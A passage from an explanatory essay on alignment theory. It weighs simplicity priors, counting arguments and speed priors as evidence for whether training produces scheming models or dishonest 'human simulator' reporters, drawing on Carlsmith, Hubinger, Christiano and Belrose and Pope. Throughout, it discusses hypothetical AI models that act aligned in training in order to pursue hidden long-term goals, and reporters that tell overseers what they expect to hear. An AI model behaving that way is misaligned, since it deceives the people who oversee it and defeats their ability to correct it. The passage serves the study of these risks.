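| 10,000 bits | 1 in 100 million | about 10^3,010 to 1 |
| 999,999 bits | about 1 in a million | about 10^301,030 to 1 |

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* also measures the problem in bits, but as odds. Hubinger guesses that developers start out "some number of bits underwater", meaning that training favours the deceptive model by that many factors of two. The number includes every bias of training, not only simplicity. Developers might make up 10 bits with something as simple as ensembling (combining several models), but 10,000 bits may require a fundamental change to training. Hubinger does not know which number is closer to the truth. Even 10,000 bits would be a trivial share of the network,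 so someone who measured the gap that way would see little to worry about in either case.

Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits is therefore fairly good news even if the strict prior is right, because 50 is much closer to 10 than to 10,000. If each independent training example favoured the aligned model by a factor of 1.001, it would take about 35,000 examples to cancel a 50-bit disadvantage and about seven million to cancel a 10,000-bit one.

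### When fifty bits would matter

The strict reading is right only if each extra bit in a model's description halves the chance that training produces it, even when the network has billions of parameters to spare. Training must also be able to reach all the candidates, so that it does not settle on whichever comes first. In Hubinger's version of low path dependence, the space of models has so many dimensions that training can reach essentially any solution with minimal loss, and it selects the simplest. Carlsmith declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

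One way to get such a prior is to choose weights at random. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, build a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more of the space of possible weights. To describe a model to within an error of ε, the code uses

length = log₂( total volume of weight space / volume of weights within ε of the model )

If the schemer's region is 2^50 times as large as the aligned model's, the schemer's description is 50 bits shorter, and a random choice of weights is 2^50 times as likely to land in its region. For random choice, then, the difference in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the odds. Whether gradient descent behaves enough like random choice for this to apply is a separate question.

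The same work suggests that counting one bit per parameter could be wrong. With n training examples, the number of bits needed to describe the model grows roughly as λ log₂ n, where λ is a measure of complexity called the learning coefficient. In a simple statistical model with no redundant parameters, each parameter adds one half to λ. With a trillion examples, each parameter would therefore add about 20 bits, and 50 parameters would add 1,000. Neural networks have a great deal of redundancy, so each of their parameters usually adds fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with a higher λ were generally harder to compress. This supports λ as a measure of complexity, but does not show how strongly training favours a low λ.

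The reassuring reading requires a different mechanism, in which training favours simplicity only because parameters are scarce and a simpler algorithm leaves more of them for other work. Saving 50 parameters would then improve performance only as much as adding 50 parameters would. If doubling the size of a network lowered its loss by 5 per cent, adding 50 parameters to a trillion would lower the loss by about four parts in a trillion. Gradient descent estimates each step from a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise would be far larger.

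Training could also fall between these extremes. If a gap of ΔK bits gives odds of 2^(βΔK) to 1, the strict prior has β = 1. With β = 0.02, a 50-bit gap gives odds of only 2 to 1, while a 10,000-bit gap still gives about 10^60 to 1. A simplicity argument for scheming therefore needs estimates of both β and the gap. Carlsmith's calculation gives a limit on the gap but no value for β.

### What thirteen parameters can do

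Recent experiments suggest that very small changes to a trained model can greatly affect its performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a 7.6-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only a few numbers, which controlled how to recombine the main components already present in those weights. Training 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, raised the model's score from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Larger models generally needed smaller changes to get most of the benefit.

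Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, so a few hundred bits were enough to make an existing ability much more useful, as the pointer idea would predict. A change's share of the network is also a poor guide to its importance, since 13 parameters are only about one in 600 million. But the result does not show how many bits it takes to give a model one goal rather than another. The model may also have seen similar problems before, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge.

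A short update can also support a guarantee about performance on new problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to compress what a model learns, in one case to a single number. It then derives such guarantees from the compressed size. These guarantees cannot distinguish an aligned model from a schemer, because both perform well on problems like those in training.

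For honest reporters, the comparison with supervised learning may be more important. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead of rewarding it for correct answers, it reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. They suspect that imitation makes a model absorb every detail of an example, including details irrelevant to getting the answer right. The standard proposal also trains a reporter to imitate human answers. If the answers are free text, a human simulator can predict how the labellers would phrase them, which a merely honest reporter cannot do. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* suggests avoiding this problem by comparing pairs of answers, and only when one is clearly better.

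### Pointers to the diamond

The pointer argument carries over to reporters only if the predictor has already computed the answer. If the predictor has a variable for whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator can point at that variable, and 50 bits may be plenty. A predictor that represents only atoms, or something stranger, has no such variable.

Even if the predictor has a concept of a diamond, the direct translator might not be simpler than the human simulator. A predictor that also models the people watching may have one variable for whether the diamond is there and another for whether the viewers think it is. A reporter that reads the first variable is a direct translator, and one that reads the second is a human simulator. Specifying either variable might take the same number of bits. The two would differ if a thief took the diamond and left the camera showing a picture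 of it, but they always have the same value in training.

The simulator takes fewer bits to specify because it can reuse the predictor's model of people, a possibility Christiano also raises in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Each candidate's reduction in bits therefore depends on a different feature of the predictor, and a predictor may contain both features, one or neither.

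The table below analyzes the four possibilities for a reporter that answers only one question, whether the diamond is in the room. "Has the concept" means that the predictor has a variable for whether the diamond is actually there.

| | Predictor models people | Predictor does not model people |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the concept** | Both reporters are pointers. The gap is probably tens of bits at most, and could favour either. | The translator is a pointer, but the simulator must include a model of a person. The translator is shorter. |
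| **Lacks the concept** | The translator must construct the concept, but the simulator is a pointer. The simulator is shorter. | Neither gets a discount. The translator is shorter only if the concept takes fewer bits than the person. |

Only the top-left case resembles Carlsmith's comparison of goals. In the top-right and bottom-left cases, one reporter is a pointer and the other has to build something substantial, so they could differ by thousands of bits or more.

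A language model trained on human writing belongs in the left-hand column, but its row is less clear. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that such models might mostly use human concepts, or might do some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation in human terms. They also thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. The experiments with 13 parameters do not settle this, because a model can reuse its abilities with few extra bits whether or not its concepts are like ours. The answer could also vary by topic. For example, a model might use a human concept of diamonds and an alien concept of camera faults.

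### One pointer or ten thousand

A translator that answers many kinds of question is at a disadvantage even when the predictor has every human concept. An aligned model may need only one pointer, to its goal, but the translator needs to connect each human concept to the right variable. If each connection took 50 bits, 10,000 concepts would take 500,000 bits. The simulator might still need only one pointer, to what a person would say.

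The translator could avoid most of this cost if the predictor's model of people already connects words to the things they refer to. Hubinger considers this possibility in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The two candidates there share a world model, W, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. They differ only in the last step. The honest function f⁺ turns the question into a statement in the model's own terms and then puts the conclusion into words. The mimicking function f⁻ looks for a conclusion about what a human would say and repeats it. If both fit the data, the honest candidate is at no disadvantage when

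K(f⁺ | W) ≤ K(f⁻ | W)

where K(f | W) is the number of extra bits needed to specify f given the world model. Without W, f⁺ is longer because it has to cover the meaning of natural language. Does W save it all of those bits? Hubinger answers "Maybe", and thinks it very plausible that it does.

There are two cases in which it might not. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would make it hard to extract the meaning of their words. Or it might represent human reasoning at a higher level but include its mistakes. The simplest way to reuse that reasoning would be to copy the mistakes too, and f⁺ would then behave like f⁻. In the example of the thief, it would report that the diamond is safe because a person would conclude that. So a detailed model of people may let the honest reporter be described in fewer bits, but it also provides a simple way to describe a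 dishonest one.

### Making honesty pay for itself

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* proposes a way for the translator's extra bits to save at least as many bits elsewhere in the model's specification. In Christiano's example, the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion. Honest answers add 10,000 bits and simulated answers add 1,000. Christiano suggests giving one model two output heads, one for each kind of answer, and specifying the model in two stages.

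The initial stage specifies half the world model and both heads, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. It leaves out everything about how people answer questions. The next stage fills in the rest, but accepts only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions. Most possible humans would not use language correctly, so this condition rules out nearly all of them. If only a fraction 2^(−10,000) would pass, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

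(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This takes the same number of bits as the simulator alone. The model here specifies the meaning of language and uses it to infer much of what people are like, whereas an ordinary simulator has to specify people and can then infer the meaning of language from them.

The proposal can remove the simulator's advantage, but Christiano does not think it can give the honest reporter an advantage. To give it one, Christiano requires the model's main head to match labels from the more careful labelling process, which takes 2,000 bits to simulate instead of 1,000. An honest head paired with a simple simulator still takes N + 1,000 bits in total, while two careful simulators take N + 2,000. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this result "somewhat-heroic".

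Hubinger found that the same trick could help dishonest models. Their second-stage condition could require the world model to predict one part of each training input from another, without involving honesty. That condition might determine most of the world model, including how people use language, so adding an honest head would save no more bits. Hubinger considered this probably the most serious problem for the original proposal.

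A revised version requires the heads to agree on every possible input where the human understands the question, not just on the training data. The model can satisfy this condition by filling in a human who understands nothing, because the heads then never have to agree. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and thinks it is close to fatal for this version.

The proposal is also worth pursuing only if training is sensitive to small differences in description length. A gap of 9,000 bits is less than one part in 100 million of Christiano's world model. If Carlsmith can dismiss a schemer's 50 bits because they are a tiny share of the network, we can dismiss the simulator's 9,000 bits for the same reason. Someone who worries about the 9,000 bits because of the odds they imply should also worry about the 50.

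### Hiding people from the predictor

Developers could instead try to move from the left-hand column of the table to the right by keeping information about people out of the predictor's training. Christiano considers this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). If the AI knew nothing about people, the simulator would have no human model to reuse. In practice, the AI would probably still learn something about people, because the objects they make partly reveal how they think. Christiano expects that training might then produce a reporter between the translator and the simulator, one that uses whatever the AI has learned about people.

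Hiding information also does not give the predictor human concepts. If the predictor lacks them, hiding information moves us from the bottom-left case to the bottom-right, where the simulator may still be shorter. The reporter's training data would help it learn to simulate the labellers, because the labelled answers contain enough information to work out how the labellers see the world. Christiano prefers to look for methods that work even when the AI understands people well, partly because it is risky to rely on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system.

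## Counting the models that fit the training data

Counting arguments compare whole classes of models rather than the description lengths of individual ones. The person making the argument estimates how many schemers and how many other models would do well in training, then infers which kind training will probably produce. Carlsmith thinks some version of this inference makes up a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers, and that other arguments rely on it too. In the simplicity argument, for instance, schemers are expected to have simpler goals only because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme.

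### From "more schemers" to "probably a schemer"

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It could want gold coins in the current episode, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself.
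2. A schemer can earn the same reward with a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode, provided that playing along is a good way to pursue them.
3. So there are more schemers that perform well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The counting argument assumes that training will eliminate every model that earns low reward, and it counts only the models that remain. This at least partly avoids a mistake in an older, cruder argument, which says developers will probably fail to give models good goals because so few of the possible goals are good. That argument neglects developers' ability to select for the goals they want. Carlsmith borrows an example from Ben Garfinkel to show the mistake. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet people build cars.

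Mark Xu reaches a similar conclusion by counting a single model's goals. A powerful model will pursue many goals as means to something else and few for their own sake. So most models that pursue a given goal, including whatever training rewards, probably pursue it as a means.

"More" is imprecise here because there seem to be infinitely many possible goals. Carlsmith notes that the argument needs a measure, which is a rule for assigning a size to each set of goals. Networks can be counted literally, because computers store each weight with limited precision and so the number of possible settings is finite. But nobody has counted how many of those settings produce schemers.

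The strict version of the argument goes directly from step 3 to step 4. To see what this assumes, let N_S be the number of schemers that do well in training and N_N the number of non-schemers that do. Let w_S and w_N be the average probability that training produces any particular one of them. Then

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = ( N_S / N_N ) × ( w_S / w_N )

This holds however training works. The strict argument uses only the ratio of the numbers, so it works only if the average probabilities are equal, or close enough that the difference doesn't outweigh the schemers' greater number.

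Carlsmith doubts that we can assume this, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might matter to gradient descent. For example, if Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. In the formula, a 20 to 1 preference for any given Mexican restaurant outweighs the 10 to 1 ratio in numbers. Someone who doesn't know which cuisine Bob prefers might reasonably spread their probability over cuisines instead of restaurants.

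Training may easily overcome even an enormous numerical advantage for schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel that advantage, and a very large training run may take more than a million. This is encouraging only if those steps remove schemers and keep the other models, which reward can't ensure while both kinds of model receive the same amount. Carlsmith hopes that schemers will do slightly worse, because their extra reasoning is a disadvantage that training might select against fairly strongly.

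The version that influences Carlsmith more is vaguer. A model could become a schemer in many ways and still earn high reward, so unless we have a strong reason to think training will avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters somewhat. A model might also aim for high reward because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility much weight by default, since it depends on one peculiar goal. The vaguer version has no rule for turning a number of goals into a probability. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled, and worries that it may feel persuasive partly because so many people in the field already take scheming seriously.

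### A proof that networks cannot learn to add

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. A network overfits when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize well, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. Among the networks that fit the data, more therefore overfit than generalize. By the parody's reasoning, training will probably produce one that overfits, other things being equal.

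Many researchers once expected neural networks with more weights than training examples to fit their training data but predict badly on new data. A standard textbook from 2006 illustrates the danger with polynomials. When polynomials have more adjustable terms than there are data points, infinitely many of them pass through every point, and almost all of those are useless between and beyond the points.

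Belrose and Pope work out the count for an experiment from 2022 in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function could assign any of these sums to each problem, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those leaves

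19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions with a perfect training score. One drawn at random would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, or 0.005 per cent. The proportion that would get more than half of them right is about one in 10^185,000,000, which Belrose and Pope's software rounded to zero. Yet networks trained on these 992 problems do generalize to new ones.

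The count also conflicts with the finding that wider networks usually generalize better in practice. It implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad. Networks generalize even though they can fit the training data without doing so. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra reward for getting held-out examples wrong. These networks had nearly perfect training scores but did little better than chance on new examples. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5 per cent right.

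A commenter on the essay cites the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. Its developers fixed this by moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned to go to the coin.

So the inference from "more" to "probably" fails badly for functions. In the formula, the functions that overfit far outnumber those that generalize, but the average probability of each overfitting function is so low that it more than offsets their number. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails along with the strict one, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit, and we would have been wrong to expect overfitting on that basis.

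### Dice, chords and the principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope blame these failures on the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice, but only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. A falling die can have any orientation in space, so if we applied the principle to orientations, we would expect to often find dice balanced on a corner. And if we treat "it happens" and "it doesn't" as the possible outcomes, the principle gives any event a probability of one half.

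Bertrand's paradox shows that the problem also arises with sensible ways of sorting outcomes. It involves an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord of that circle (a straight line between two points on it). How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides?

One way to draw the chord is to pick its two ends at random. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord, the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. The three corners divide the circle into equal arcs, so the probability is 1/3.

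We could also pick a radius, choose a random point along it and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. A side of the triangle crosses the radius halfway along, so the chord is longer than the side if the point lies in the inner half, which has probability 1/2. Finally, we could choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the disc. The chord is then longer than the side if its midpoint lies within a concentric circle with half the radius. This circle has a quarter of the disc's area, so the probability is 1/4.

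Each method treats all its options equally, and none is obviously right. A random chord has no probability of being long until someone says how the chord is drawn. Likewise, the probability that a random model that does well in training is a schemer depends on how the model is drawn. We could spread our probability evenly over goals, over functions from inputs to outputs, over programs or over settings of the weights. Each choice gives schemers a different share of the probability, and gradient descent may not match any of these distributions.

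One could try to rescue indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome, as the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes. If a network's goals explained its behaviour, this would allow us to count goals but not behaviours, but Belrose and Pope deny that goals explain behaviour. They also conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The attack on indifference can't support that figure by itself. If counting goals doesn't tell us what training produces, it can't show that schemers are either likely or unlikely. A probability that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope believe that such evidence exists, but their essay only sketches it.

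### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that a count of functions is worthless but argued that we should count programs instead. Suppose the data are a few points on a straight line. Many different programs draw that line, since we can make new ones by adding comments, or any other text that has no effect, to the shortest. A count of programs has to include them all, whereas in the parody there is only one way to learn the line and a huge number of ways to memorize the points.

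For example, consider all programs exactly 40 bits long. Suppose a program follows the general rule whenever 10 particular bits have the right values, and the other 30 bits then have no effect. Suppose also that a program that memorizes the training answers needs 25 bits to store them, and its other 15 bits determine what it does with all other inputs.

| | General rule | Memorizer |
|---|---|---|
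| Bits with fixed values | 10 | 25 |
| Bits free to vary | 30 | 15 |
| Programs | 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 | 2^15 = 32,768 |
| Different functions | 1 | up to 32,768 |

Counting functions favors the memorizers over the rule by up to 32,768 to 1, but counting programs favors the rule by 32,768 to 1. The simplicity prior gives exactly the same odds as counting programs, because 2^(−10) / 2^(−25) = 2^15 = 32,768.

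This happens even without a special preference for short programs. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* compares a program of 1,000 bits with one of 2,000. The shorter program can be padded to 2,000 bits with dead code, and a few of the added bits must mark where the dead code ends. The rest can take any value, so the program has nearly 2^1,000 versions of that length, all with the same output as the original. Someone who gave every 2,000-bit program the same probability would therefore still strongly favour the simpler program.

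This answers the parody. Specifying one of 19,999 possible sums takes about 14.3 bits, so a program that memorized all 992 training answers would have to store about 14,000 bits. A program that adds is far shorter in any ordinary programming language. Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, by arguing that a network that overfits is simple because it can output the same thing for every new problem. But such a network still has to get the training problems right and then switch to the fixed output, and describing that switch takes extra bits. Carlsmith made much the same objection.

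A schemer can work out the right answers whatever its goal is. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes points out that far more programs begin with "the goal is" followed by any word than with "the goal is helpfulness". The string "the goal is" is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", so counting the programs and measuring their length favour the same kind of model.

The 40-bit programs can illustrate this for schemers, again with invented numbers. Suppose an aligned model needs 20 fixed bits, which leaves 2^20 programs. A schemer needs an instruction to act aligned in training for the sake of whatever long-term goal the next bits describe. If this instruction takes 12 bits, there are 2^28 schemers, or 256 for every aligned model. If it takes 25 bits, there are 2^15 schemers, and aligned models outnumber them 32 to 1.

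These figures assume that every setting of the free bits describes a goal worth scheming for. If only one in a thousand did, the schemers' lead of 256 to 1 would become a deficit of about 4 to 1. The result therefore depends on how many bits it takes to make a model scheme at all and on what fraction of possible goals are worth scheming for, not just on how many goals are possible.

Byrnes grants that a count of programs is evidence against a network's having the ability to plan and deceive, because randomly chosen weights almost never produce that ability. But Byrnes argues that training has already overcome this obstacle in the very capable models that people who worry about scheming have in mind. In the example, this argument favors 12 bits over 25. It doesn't apply to a system too weak to scheme, and Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger when a model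 can't scheme for other reasons.

### Only one aligned model?

Critics replied that Hubinger had not been counting programs or weights. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger finds essentially only one internally aligned model, which he calls a Jesus. There are more corrigibly aligned models, or Martin Luthers, because a model could point to what its developers want in several equivalent ways. There are many more deceptively aligned models, or Pascals, because they could care about anything.

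If we count settings of the weights, "only one" can't be literally true. The order of the neurons within a layer usually makes no difference to what a network computes, as long as their connections move with them. A single layer of 100 neurons can be arranged in 100 × 99 × … × 1 orders, or about 9 × 10^157, all of which compute the same function. Schemers have such copies too, so reordering alone need not favour either side. But the copies do suggest that "only one" in the talk refers to something other than weights.

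Hubinger replied that the talk presented the argument at a very high level, and that the argument had always been about ways of implementing a model. Hubinger usually thinks of it as a count over strings of bits, or over programs with limited computation, because these are the most realistic priors that anyone can reason about in general terms. The talk gives this reading some support, because Hubinger repeatedly measures models in bits, which would make little sense if the argument counted functions. However, Hubinger once told a questioner that "model space" could mean either the space of weights or the space of functions, and that the two corresponded fairly closely, but the 40-bit example shows that they can differ greatly.

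Alex Turner, a researcher who shares many of Belrose and Pope's doubts, agrees that weight settings are much better to count than functions. The more serious complaint is that a valid argument would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming, and Turner points out that Hubinger concedes we do not understand weight space well enough to do that. Counting strings of bits instead avoids this difficulty, but only by replacing neural networks with an idealized learner that nobody could build. Turner regards such a count as even weaker evidence than a count of functions, which networks do at least compute.

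That last judgment seems too harsh. Counting programs gives the right answer for addition, where counting functions is wrong by a factor with millions of digits. This is some reason to trust the program count on other questions, but a limited one, because plenty of other measures would also favour addition over memorizing. Researchers have begun to measure volumes in weight space directly, but only for functions much simpler than scheming.

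One participant in the debate tried to describe a valid count. A capable agent computes many predictions about the distant future because it needs them to plan, but it needs to compute only one quantity that tracks reward almost perfectly. If training picked the model's goal at random from the quantities the network already computes, the goal would therefore be much more likely to be some long-run outcome than reward. This version at least specifies what to count, and a researcher could in principle look for those quantities inside a network. But it still relies on a form of the disputed assumption, because it supposes that the network has a separate place for a goal and that training fills it more or less at random.

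### What Bob's golf says about Bob's dinner

Carlsmith's own reply to Belrose and Pope, which doesn't depend on finding the correct count, is that a counting argument can fail in one case and still be reasonable in another. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them. Chinese food seems a good guess. We then learn that last week, in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, Bob went golfing. Counting venues would have led us to guess the cinema, but it's not clear that we should now think Chinese food much less likely. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks, and that the failure of that prediction doesn't require us to dismiss schemers.

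Anyone who argues that networks do not scheme because they do not overfit has to name a property that training favours, and show that good generalizers have it and schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but proponents of the simplicity argument deny that it disfavours schemers. Another candidate is behaving the same way in training and afterwards, but a schemer may have this property in one sense, because it pursues the same goal throughout.

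Carlsmith also asks what should replace indifference. If we know only that one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer, we would surely give each of them about one chance in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to pick murderers fairly, the way people design dice to roll fairly. An account that rules out equal probabilities for models should explain why they seem right for townspeople.

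The golf example makes a fair point, but it understates the record against counting. Bob went against the numbers once, whereas counting functions has wrongly predicted what networks learn in task after task, and networks would have little commercial use if those predictions had been right. If Bob had chosen the rarer option on every outing for years, we would stop using the city directory to guess where he ate. We would then have no opinion based on the directory, which is different from being confident that he avoids Chinese food.

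Counting models gives the probability of each kind if the measure used matches how training selects models. With any other measure, even a ratio of 2^100 to 1 may be uninformative. If we know little about what training favours, and have not ruled out that it favours schemers, the hazy argument still gives us reason not to be confident of getting an aligned model. But we cannot use it to estimate how likely a schemer is, because we do not know how to convert the large number of possible goals into a probability.

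### One translation, many imitations

A similar argument is available for reporters, and it's easy to find it persuasive:

1. Given what the predictor knows, there is only one honest way to answer each question, so there is only one direct translator.
2. Many dishonest reporters would match human answers on easy questions. One simulates a novice, another an expert who checks a hundred flaws in the camera, another an expert with an AI assistant. Others follow no human at all once the questions become hard.
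3. So more of the reporters that fit the training data are dishonest than honest.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a dishonest reporter.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions about tampering that no human could detect, and that the training data fix the answers to all the easier questions. A model could then answer the 1,000 hard questions in 2^1,000, or about 10^301, different ways, and in only one of them is every answer honest.

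The overfitting parody applies to this argument even more directly than to the one about schemers, because the parody and this argument both count functions from questions to answers. If the hard questions are replaced with 1,000 new photographs of cats and dogs, there are again 2^1,000 ways to label them and only one is entirely correct, yet a well-trained classifier gets most of them right. The count also fails to favour the human simulator, because a simulator of one particular person is a single function, just like the translator. Anyone who took the count seriously should instead expect a reporter that answers at random and is right about half the time.

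What we know about generalization rules out models that answer new questions with gibberish, so the naive count fails. But it doesn't help us choose between the translator and the simulator, because both follow a regular rule that extends to new questions. A classifier's success on new photographs doesn't favor either one, since people can label those photographs correctly, which makes "what is in the picture" the same as "what a person would say is in it".

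Counting programs fixes this problem. Suppose programs are 40 bits long and the translator needs 20 of those bits fixed, so that 2^20 programs implement it. Suppose also that there are eight human simulators, each of which needs 23 bits fixed. Each simulator then has 2^17 programs, an eighth as many as the translator, so the eight together have the same number as the translator. With 64 simulators of the same length, dishonest programs would outnumber honest ones 8 to 1. The number of simulators therefore matters, but each doubling of it makes up for only one bit of extra length.

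Even that may be generous, because the simulators share much of their code. If eight of them share a 20-bit model of a person and use 3 more bits to specify how well informed that person is, the whole family takes up as much of the space of programs as one 20-bit program would. The comparison is therefore again between the length of the translator and the length of what the simulators share, and the result depends on whether the predictor already has the concept of a diamond and a model of people.

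The counting argument for reporters is weaker here than the one for schemers. Almost any long-term goal could make a schemer behave well in training, because good behaviour helps achieve almost any goal, so the bits of its program that describe its goal can take almost any value. The bits that describe a simulated person are far more constrained, because a person chosen at random from all conceivable ones would not speak the language, let alone agree with the labellers about easy questions. This is why, in Christiano's scheme for offsetting the bits needed to describe honesty, agreement with the honest answers could save 10,000 bits. The remaining simulators can differ only in ways that do not affect their answers to easy questions, such as what they know about transistors.

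Premise 1 is also doubtful, for the same reason as the claim that there is "only one" aligned model. The predictor may store the diamond's position in several places, and a reporter could read any of them. Reporters could also differ on borderline cases, such as a diamond with a chip missing, and still be honest about whether a thief has taken it. So there are many translators, even if we count programs that compute the same function as one. Whether translator programs outnumber simulator programs depends on the particular predictor, and we can't settle it by listing the kinds of people a reporter might simulate.

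None of this gives the translator a clear advantage. If the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, the translator might need 35 fixed bits while a simulator still needs 23. A single simulator would then have 4,096 times as many programs as the translator, even before counting any other simulators.

### One bad reporter is enough

Christiano and colleagues don't make the counting argument in their report on the vault because they don't need it. One plausible failure is enough for the breaker to win their game, so the number of other bad reporters doesn't matter.

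Their claim and the conclusion of a counting argument have different forms:

| | Worst-case claim | Probability claim |
|---|---|---|
| What it asserts | This method could plausibly produce a dishonest reporter | This method will produce one with probability p |
| What supports it | One coherent example that fits the training data | A measure over all reporters that fit |
| What would defeat it | A good reason to think the example cannot arise | A better measure, or evidence about what training favours |

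The objection to the principle of indifference therefore does not affect the worst-case claim. Even if Belrose and Pope are right that we can learn nothing about what training produces by counting functions, the human simulator still fits every label, and the developer still has no reason to rule it out. A builder who told the breaker "you cannot infer that simulators are likely" would be correct but would still lose, because the breaker's argument does not depend on that inference.

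The theorem of Friedl and colleagues has the same form. Its indifference condition means only that training *may* produce any of the agents that perform optimally. This is much weaker than the similarly named principle of indifference, which would assign each of those agents equal probability.

Such results show only that training could go wrong, and a company can't use them to work out whether the chance is 1 per cent or 90. If we give equal probability to one translator and one simulator that fit the data equally well, the probability of dishonesty is a half. If we divide the simulators into novices, experts and experts with assistants, and again give each candidate an equal share, it rises to three quarters. If we also divide the translators by which copy of the diamond's position they read, it falls again. The answer depends on how we divide the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox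 about the random chord of a circle.

Both kinds of claim are useful. A researcher who wants a method that will still work on much more capable predictors has reason to require that it work in the worst plausible case, since nobody knows which case will arise. A developer choosing between two imperfect methods needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is to fail, and knowing only that both could fail is little help.

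Some evidence about probability still matters, however, because the breaker's counterexample has to be plausible. If experiments showed that gradient descent reliably found translators, even for predictors whose concepts made the translator's description much longer than the simulator's, then the simulator would no longer be a plausible outcome and the breaker would need another counterexample.

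## Speed priors: which candidate does less computation

A simplicity prior ignores how long a model takes to run, so it doesn't penalize the schemer's extra reasoning or the human simulator's inference. A speed prior penalizes this work by giving less weight to models that need more computation. Computer scientists have used the name for one specific prior since 2000, but alignment researchers use it for any weighting of this kind. These versions differ enough to favor different candidates.

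### What counts as fast

One way to measure speed is to count the steps a program takes. The count varies with the input, so a speed prior can penalize either the maximum or the average. Suppose an honest program takes 100 steps on each of 99 easy inputs and 1,000 steps on one hard input. A scheming program does the same work but spends 50 extra steps plotting on every easy input. Both have a maximum of 1,000 steps, so a prior on the maximum penalizes them equally. Their averages are 109 and 158.5, so a prior on the average favours the honest program. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) recommends penalizing the average for this reason.

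In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger suggests that a penalty on average computation would discourage deception on easy inputs, where it is wasted effort. On inputs that need long and complex reasoning anyway, deception may still be the easiest route to a good answer. The same model might then be deceptive on some inputs and not on others.

Speed priors can also measure the size or depth of a circuit. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a new bit from one or two others. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, checking whether 1,024 bits are all ones takes 1,023 two-input gates. The depth is 1,023 if the gates form a chain, but only 10 if they combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. Size measures the total work, and depth measures how long the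 work takes when as many gates as possible run in parallel.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that running time alone can't define a prior over programs. Infinitely many programs finish within ten steps, because a program can contain any amount of code that it never reaches, and their weights would add up to infinity. A prior based on running time therefore also needs something like a simplicity term. A prior based on circuit size doesn't need one, because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. The number of gates is itself a kind of description length, so penalizing circuit size discourages both complexity and computation.

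Ordinary neural networks fit these definitions only loosely. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same arithmetic on every input, whether or not it is useful. The network's depth limits how much it can compute but doesn't penalise each step. Extra reasoning can still put a model at a disadvantage by using layers that could have improved its answer. Carlsmith notes that speed could matter either because wasted computation lowers reward or because training favours faster algorithms even when the reward is the same.

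### Looking up an answer or working it out

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a charge for computation to the reporter's loss:

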